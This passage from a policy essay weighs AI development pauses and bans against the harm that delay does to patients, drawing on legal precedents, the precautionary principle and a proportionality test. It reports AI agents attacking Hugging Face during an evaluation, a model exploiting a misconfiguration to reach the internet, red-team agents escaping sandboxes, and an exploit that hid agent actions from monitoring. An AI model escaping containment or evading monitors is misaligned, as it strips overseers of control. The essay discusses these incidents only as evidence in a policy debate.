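A short hold is at least as easy to defend as drug approval. It is a small burden for most people, they can use other models in the meantime, and testers have a finished product to examine. The evidence of danger is weaker than it was for smallpox, but finding out more is worth a wait of a few weeks.

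The decades-long halt has no close precedent. It would last longer than Japan's shutdown, and patients couldn't escape it by moving to another country as long as the treaty held. The worst individual loss is the same as for drug approval, but many more people could suffer it. Only an extraordinary danger could justify such a halt. Supporters who accept this are relying on the scale argument again, and the comparison with airport security no longer adds anything to their case.

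### How far the precedents reach

The precedents show that a restriction isn't wrong simply because the patient didn't consent to it. If it were, the FDA would have been wrong to keep thalidomide off the market, and Cambridge would have been wrong to fine Jacobson. Very few people believe that. Opponents of a restriction need another objection, such as that it is too heavy for the danger or that it can't work.

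Supporters sometimes also treat people's tolerance of a burden as evidence that it is fair. Travellers may tolerate screening because the inconvenience on any single trip is too small to protest, or because they believe screening works better than it does. Surveys after 2001 found that passengers would accept some inconvenience to feel more secure, but they can feel secure even when a checkpoint misses bombs. Most people also tolerate slow drug approvals because they don't see the victims. Travellers put up with the shoe rule for nineteen years, despite complaining about it, although no one had established that it was needed.

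Moving from light burdens to heavy ones is more dangerous, as *Buck v. Bell* (1927) shows. The Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had labelled "feeble-minded". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes cited *Jacobson* and reasoned that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes. American states went on to sterilise more than 60,000 people under such laws. The fear that hereditary defects would overwhelm society rested on bad science, and later investigators found no good evidence that Buck had any intellectual disability.

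Holmes should not have treated sterilisation like vaccination. A vaccination leaves a sore arm, while sterilisation takes away the chance of having children, and smallpox was a real threat, unlike the danger Holmes cited. Anyone who uses a fifteen-minute airport search to justify AI restrictions that lead to a patient's death has to address the same two differences. Supporters of the restrictions can argue that the danger from AI is much better founded than the one Holmes cited, and many AI researchers would agree. But they have to support that claim with evidence about AI, which the comparison with airport security doesn't provide.

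## Whether a restriction works and is no heavier than necessary

Suppose a government slows AI, the woman with cancer dies before her drug arrives, and the chance of a catastrophe stays the same. No plausible moral view would defend that policy. Utilitarians would object that she died for no benefit, and threshold deontologists would object that nothing at stake could override her rights. Premise 2 of the scale argument, that the restriction lowers the risk, therefore matters morally as well as practically. So does premise 5, because if a lighter measure would have made people equally safe, the extra burden on her achieved nothing.

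### What a pause would be for

Delay makes AI safer only if people use the time well. Researchers have to do the technical work on Amodei's list, such as alignment and testing, and governments have to write rules and hire people to enforce them. The campaigner Joep Meindertsma said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a pause would give people time to work out how to build and use AI safely and to get the right regulations in place.

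In an August 2026 letter, the US senator Bernie Sanders told Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to keep their word and stop, since all three companies had once promised to pause if their technology became too dangerous. Townhall's *Sen. Bernie Sanders Calls for a Total Pause in All AI Development* (2026) printed much of the letter. In September Sanders called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, and cited the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reported Patel's objection that an immediate pause would make an AI takeover more likely. Patel asked, "Pause to do what?" He would support a pause to ensure that the systems about to build their own successors were well monitored, aligned, and able to align those successors.

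Sanders' answer, which Patel probably wouldn't accept, is to ban superintelligence permanently. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* lists the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published on 23 September. If nobody may ever build superintelligence, a pause needn't produce a safe way to build it and only has to last until the ban takes effect. But a permanent ban would harm people much more than a pause would. Common Dreams' *'Global Financial Crisis?'* reports that Sanders would ban any AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Patients would never get a cure that required such a system.

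Paul Christiano, a longtime alignment researcher, comes closer to what Patel asked for by proposing a pause with a purpose and a condition for ending it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can, and he wants to pause progress in frontier algorithms until security and alignment have caught up.

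Researchers disagree about how much they could learn during a pause. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose expected a pause to send alignment research into a "winter". She argued that before 2020 researchers had no general-purpose models to experiment on, and most of the theories they developed turned out to be useless. But during a pause now, researchers would still have the existing models, and *We're Not Ready* argues that they can already learn a huge amount from these. Belrose's objection is therefore strongest against a long pause, since researchers would eventually run out of new things to learn from old models.

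### What OpenAI's pauses achieved

OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 provide some evidence of what extra time can achieve. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company said it slowed down in August because of the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach a critical level of hacking ability. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it intended to release.

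Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the pause to attack its own research systems to find weaknesses and to extend automated monitoring to more of its models' activity. Around the same time, the company tightened network restrictions and isolated untrusted code more strictly. Staff are supposed to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Monitoring increases the computing power an activity needs by an estimated 20%, and the stricter security significantly delayed research.

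These measures didn't prevent another incident. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October. The exercise also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a common data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems, so the pause also helped people who had nothing to do with OpenAI.

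In a pilot review earlier in 2026, two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

Two short pauses led to real repairs, mostly to security. OpenAI might have made some of them without pausing, and most of the evidence comes from the company itself. Nobody has estimated how much the repairs lowered the risk of catastrophe, and the scale argument depends on that number.

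### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying AI's benefits. A reader who supports a pause thought most were straw men. The table gives eight of Bostrom's worries with the reader's replies.

| Bostrom's worry | The reader's reply |
|---|---|
| A pause comes too early, seems pointless and makes people unwilling to pause later | Perhaps true of 2023, unlikely in 2026 |
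| Work moves underground or to less careful countries | That would be a failed pause, which doesn't make acceleration safer |
| An exemption for national security moves AI into the military | Also a failed pause |
| A recession makes people pessimistic and hostile | The economy did well before advanced AI |
| The world waits longer for AI that could reduce other dangers | More advanced AI may well add dangers |
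| Enforcement leads towards totalitarian government | Controls on nuclear material haven't done so |
| Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead afterwards | A successful pause would stop those too |
| A temporary pause becomes permanent | It should last until the world agrees to lift it |

The reader is right that a failed pause doesn't prove that speed is safe. But a legislature can't vote for a successful pause, only for an attempt that may fail. Suppose a one-year slowdown lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if it works, and raises it by 1 point if it backfires. If it works with probability *q*, the expected reduction is

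2*q* − (1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1

percentage points. The slowdown has to work more than a third of the time to add any safety at all. Under the assumptions that made a year's delay cost 0.67 points, it must work at least 56% of the time to save as many lives as it costs.

The chance that a pause works depends partly on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use a lead of a few months for extra precautions, because no new authority has to enforce the pause and it ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but carries more risk of bureaucracy and militarisation. An international ban would leave developers few places to relocate to, but it is the hardest pause to end.

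*Stop AI now* observes that the United States could pause alone faster than it could negotiate a treaty, and that China wouldn't overtake it immediately. That might justify a short American pause, but not one that continues after China catches up. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* imagines America shutting its laboratories, some researchers emigrating, and the same systems being under development one to four years later in countries that care less about safety. Christiano also fears that if a company held back a very powerful system, someone might steal it.

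The same essay tells other stories about poorly targeted rules. In one, an outdated law forces a safety team to spend its time fixing a model's trouble recognising people with facial tattoos instead of investigating a capability that worries them. In another, a licence requirement eliminates freely available models and doubles the profits of the biggest companies. The essay presents these fictional stories as patterns rather than predictions. Still, a company that profits from a restriction has a reason to defend it even if the restriction doesn't reduce the risk.

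We can roughly estimate the sudden jump at the end of a pause. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett notes that the price of computing has halved every two to three years, and cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given result in image recognition halves about every nine months. If both trends continued through a two-year pause, the same budget would afterwards go

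2^(24/9) × 2^(24/30) ≈ 11

times as far. After six weeks, it would go only about 15% further. Pausing would probably slow some of this progress, since researchers also learn from training large models. But the longer the pause, the more carefully governments would have to control the restart.

### Pauses that don't end

Barnett divides past moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans. Scientists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, a method of combining genes from different organisms. But the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty in 1963, and many countries still ban human cloning. After the Fukushima accident, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, then expanded this into a programme to close every plant. In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that laws would delay advanced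 AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

One reason is that nobody knows how to prove a model safe, since a deceptive model might behave well in every test. Barnett doubted that companies could provide such proof within decades if a law required it. Bostrom describes another reason, which is that officials could postpone AI each time the launch date came round, like a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each new group will have good personal reasons to wait, though sick people won't.

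A long ban would also need stricter enforcement as training got cheaper. Barnett estimated in 2023 that 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft treaty, cost about $1 million. Inspectors might eventually have to monitor home computers and even the exchange of research ideas. Countries would also have a stronger incentive to cheat than tax havens do now. Barnett therefore thinks a ban would probably need a global police state to last more than a few decades, though he says this is uncertain.

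Belrose put the chance of tyranny at 30–40% if a global pause worked, and the risk of extinction from a technical failure of alignment at only 1–2%. On those figures, even a ban that removed the whole alignment risk would be worthwhile only if tyranny were less than about a twentieth as bad as extinction. If the risk of extinction were 50%, the ban would be worthwhile even if tyranny and extinction were equally bad. One critic replied that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has mostly contained nuclear weapons without a world government. That is a good reason to doubt Belrose's figure for a pause of a few years, while advanced AI still needs enormous data centres, but a weaker reason to doubt it for a ban of several decades.

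Some supporters of a pause think that waiting for the perfect moment is riskier than starting too early. *AI pause the case for ASAP* points out that a pause takes time to arrange and suggests that pausing once would make it easier to pause again. Liron Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable* (2026), welcomed the order on Fable 5 as proof that the government can act, though he called the way it acted a "clown show". Prakash Narayanan, one of the hosts, said that such selective, improvised regulation makes the industry distrust the government. This kind of precedent may therefore make a pause easier to impose but harder to run well.

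### The precautionary principle

Since nobody can calculate these risks reliably, people often appeal to the precautionary principle. Few people object to the weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require precautions whenever an activity might do serious harm, and make the activity's supporters prove that it is safe.

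In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option. Applied to AI, it forbids development, which might kill everyone, and it also forbids slowing development, which might let patients die or put a reckless developer ahead. Doing nothing is no safer, so the principle forbids that too. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Someone who has just read about rogue agents will probably think first of a catastrophe, while a cancer patient will probably think first of a drug that could be delayed.

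Stephen Gardiner offered a narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, a rule called maximin, but only under certain conditions:

- We have no reliable probabilities.
- We care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could end in a way we can't accept.
- The feared outcomes are realistic.

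The wide range of estimates of AI risk largely meets the first condition. But the woman with cancer cares a great deal about further gains, because she would die under the cautious option. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a few weeks of caution much more strongly than a halt so long that most patients would die before it ended.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel answers Sunstein by requiring consistency. We choose how serious a harm must be and how much evidence we need, then check whether the precaution itself could cause an equally serious harm on equally good evidence. If it could, the principle can't justify it. Among the remaining precautions, we should prefer the less burdensome ones. Suppose a plausible way for AI to kill a billion people is enough to justify a restriction. A six-week hold on one model couldn't plausibly do that much damage,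 so it passes. A thirty-year halt might, if it led to a global tyranny or left people without a defence against an engineered plague. Its supporters would have to show that those dangers are less plausible than the one they want to prevent.

Sunstein himself thinks it may be reasonable to eliminate a catastrophic worst case when nobody can assign probabilities, provided the burden isn't too great and the precaution doesn't create a catastrophic risk of its own. In later work he added that it is worth accepting some burden to keep options open when a loss would be irreversible. This favours short holds more than very long ones, because patients' deaths are irreversible too.

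### Who has to prove what

Belrose argued that since governments don't pause most new technologies, those who want a moratorium must show that its benefits clearly and significantly outweigh its costs. One reader replied that we should pause if the expected benefits even slightly exceed the expected costs. Governments may have failed to pause other technologies for bad reasons, or because few of those technologies could do as much damage as AI.

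A defender of the presumption imagined a leader deciding whether to silence a professor with repugnant views. Even if an adviser calculates that censorship would do slightly more good than harm, the defender said, the leader should refuse, because such calculations often miss indirect effects, such as frightening other professors. The reader answered with the example of a hunter whose new gun seems 51% likely to shoot him and 49% likely to hit the tiger he needs for food. The hunter should put the gun down even if he can't say exactly what is wrong with it. The defender saw no similar presumption in the hunter's case, whereas a government that invents a rule and forces everyone to follow it owes them a justification.

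The reader has the better argument about the arithmetic. If estimates of a pause's benefits tend to be too high, we should lower them. Suppose experts expect a one-year delay to reduce the risk by 1 point, but we think such forecasts are usually half a point too optimistic. The corrected figure is 0.5 points, below the 0.67 needed in the earlier example. Demanding a further margin would count the same doubt twice. But the defender is right that governments should explain why they use force, and that explanation should include the indirect effects.

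Developers also need to justify the risks they impose on people who didn't agree to them. Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for AI's benefits, according to Common Dreams, and Sanders asked him which ones. That is a fair question, and patients could ask Sanders which bad things they should accept for a pause. It makes sense for the burden of proof to depend on the decision. A company that wants to release a model after it fails a test should have to show that it has fixed the problem, and a government that wants to extend a pause should have to show that more time will help.

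### Proportionality in four steps

Courts in many countries use a proportionality test when a law limits people's rights. It has four steps:

1. **Legitimate aim.** The government must be pursuing something it may properly pursue.
2. **Suitability.** The measure must help to achieve that aim.
3. **Necessity.** No less burdensome measure would achieve it equally well.
4. **Balance.** The benefit must be worth the burden.

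Germany's Constitutional Court helped develop the test in a 1958 case about a man whom Bavaria had refused permission to open a pharmacy. The state argued that too many pharmacies would compete too fiercely and sell medicines carelessly. The court accepted that protecting public health was legitimate, but held that Bavaria could do so by supervising pharmacists instead of keeping new ones out. An AI restriction that shuts out small firms could fail the test for the same reason.

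### Withholding a model that failed its tests

Suppose a new model fails a safety test and a regulator forbids its release for six weeks while the company investigates. Protecting the public is a legitimate aim.

Whether the hold is suitable depends on the danger. Withholding a model keeps it from criminals who would buy access, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an evaluation inside OpenAI. If a model might escape from the laboratory, the regulator also has to restrict internal use and require protection against theft.

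The test itself may be wrong. Suppose one model in a hundred is dangerous, and the test catches 90% of dangerous models but also fails 5% of safe ones. The chance that a model that fails is dangerous is then

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

so the alarm is probably false, but 15% may be far too high to ignore. A second, independent test of the same quality would raise the figure to about 77% if the model failed again, and lower it to 2% if it passed. Getting that information is a good reason for a short hold and a poor reason for a long one.

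At the necessity step, the regulator has to consider lighter measures. If the only problem is that the model can give dangerous information about viruses, the company could filter those answers and give vetted scientists full access. But if the model deceived its testers, filtering certain topics wouldn't fix the problem, and a complete hold is easier to justify.

Now suppose the model would save 100,000 lives a year, so that six weeks cost about 11,500 lives. If a dangerous model has one chance in 1,000 of killing everyone, releasing this one would lead to

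0.15 × 0.001 × 8.3 billion ≈ 1.2 million

deaths in expectation. The hold passes the balance easily if it prevents even a small part of that. But if a dangerous model would instead enable attacks on hospitals that killed 5,000 people, the expected toll is only about 750, and the hold would cost more lives than it saved. Few models would save 100,000 lives a year, so most holds would be easier to justify than this one. A regulator should still have to say which danger it fears.

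### A global halt lasting decades

The halt in the draft treaty also has a legitimate aim, which is to prevent extinction. To succeed, it would have to keep working for decades while training got cheaper and cheating more profitable, and alignment researchers would have to make progress mostly without new frontier models. Even if the halt eventually failed, it might gain many useful years, so it probably passes the suitability step, though this is much less certain than for a short hold.

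It is harder to show that the halt is no heavier than necessary. *We're Not Ready* describes an alternative, in which a pause ends once developers can safely go a little further and resumes before the next dangerous step. Bostrom would prefer a short pause late in development, when there is a real system to test. Supporters of the halt can reply that governments can't try a lighter measure first and learn from its failure if the failure kills everyone. That reply is strong for someone who thinks the next step is likely to be fatal. If the risk is closer to 10%, governments could stop before each dangerous step and renew the pause as long as the evidence required it. The pauses might still add up to decades, as *We're Not Ready* acknowledges, but nobody would have to decide that in advance.

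To test the balance, take a thirty-year halt and assume that 62 million people now alive die each year, or 1.86 billion in total. If only people alive today count and AI would have saved a tenth of those who die, a halt that starts from a 10% risk must lower it by about 2 percentage points. If AI would have saved them all, the halt must lower the risk by

0.9 × 1.86 / (8.3 − 1.86) ≈ 0.26

or 26 points, which is impossible because the whole risk is only 10. At a 95% risk, 1.4 points would be enough. So people as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently support the halt. At 10%, it passes only if AI would do much less for patients than optimists expect, or if future generations count heavily as well. It would also need to avoid the tyranny that Belrose and Barnett fear. A government that isn't confident of all this should choose renewable pauses instead.

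### Cheaper measures and lighter designs

Some measures, such as monitoring, add safety without delaying cures much. If a company spends $1 billion on computing for risky activities, monitoring at OpenAI's rate would cost about $200 million. At $10 million a life, that would be worth spending if it prevented one attack on a hospital that would have killed 20 people. Customers might pay a little more, but hardly any patient would wait longer for a drug. Barnett suggests compulsory liability insurance and licences for releasing powerful systems. Protection against theft would also make any later pause safer, since a company could hold back a model with less fear of having it stolen.

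Lighter measures have limits, though. An agent with the exploit that METR and Redwood found could have avoided OpenAI's monitoring. If serious danger remains even with good safeguards, a pause may still be necessary. The lighter measures should come first because they burden uninvolved people so little.

When a pause is necessary, good design can reduce its burden. An end date makes the government renew the pause openly instead of letting it continue by default. A date alone could end the pause too soon, so the law should also state what evidence would justify an extension. OpenAI did something like this in August when it held back its largest training run. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reported that the company would first run smaller experiments to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. However, OpenAI would judge that evidence itself, and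 a company losing money during a pause has a reason to accept weak evidence. An outside evaluator could make the decision more credible.

A trigger can delay a restriction's burden until a danger appears. The promises that Sanders quoted worked this way. Meta, for example, said it would stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk that the company couldn't reduce. The trigger has to be measurable, or the company and its critics will disagree about whether a model has set it off. To avoid a sudden jump when development resumes, regulators could raise the limit on computing power in stages and test the models at each stage.

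Exemptions need the most care. Letting hospitals keep existing tools and researchers train specialised medical models would spare many patients harm at little risk. An exemption for military projects, as Bostrom warns, could let the most dangerous work continue in secret while patients were still waiting for treatment.
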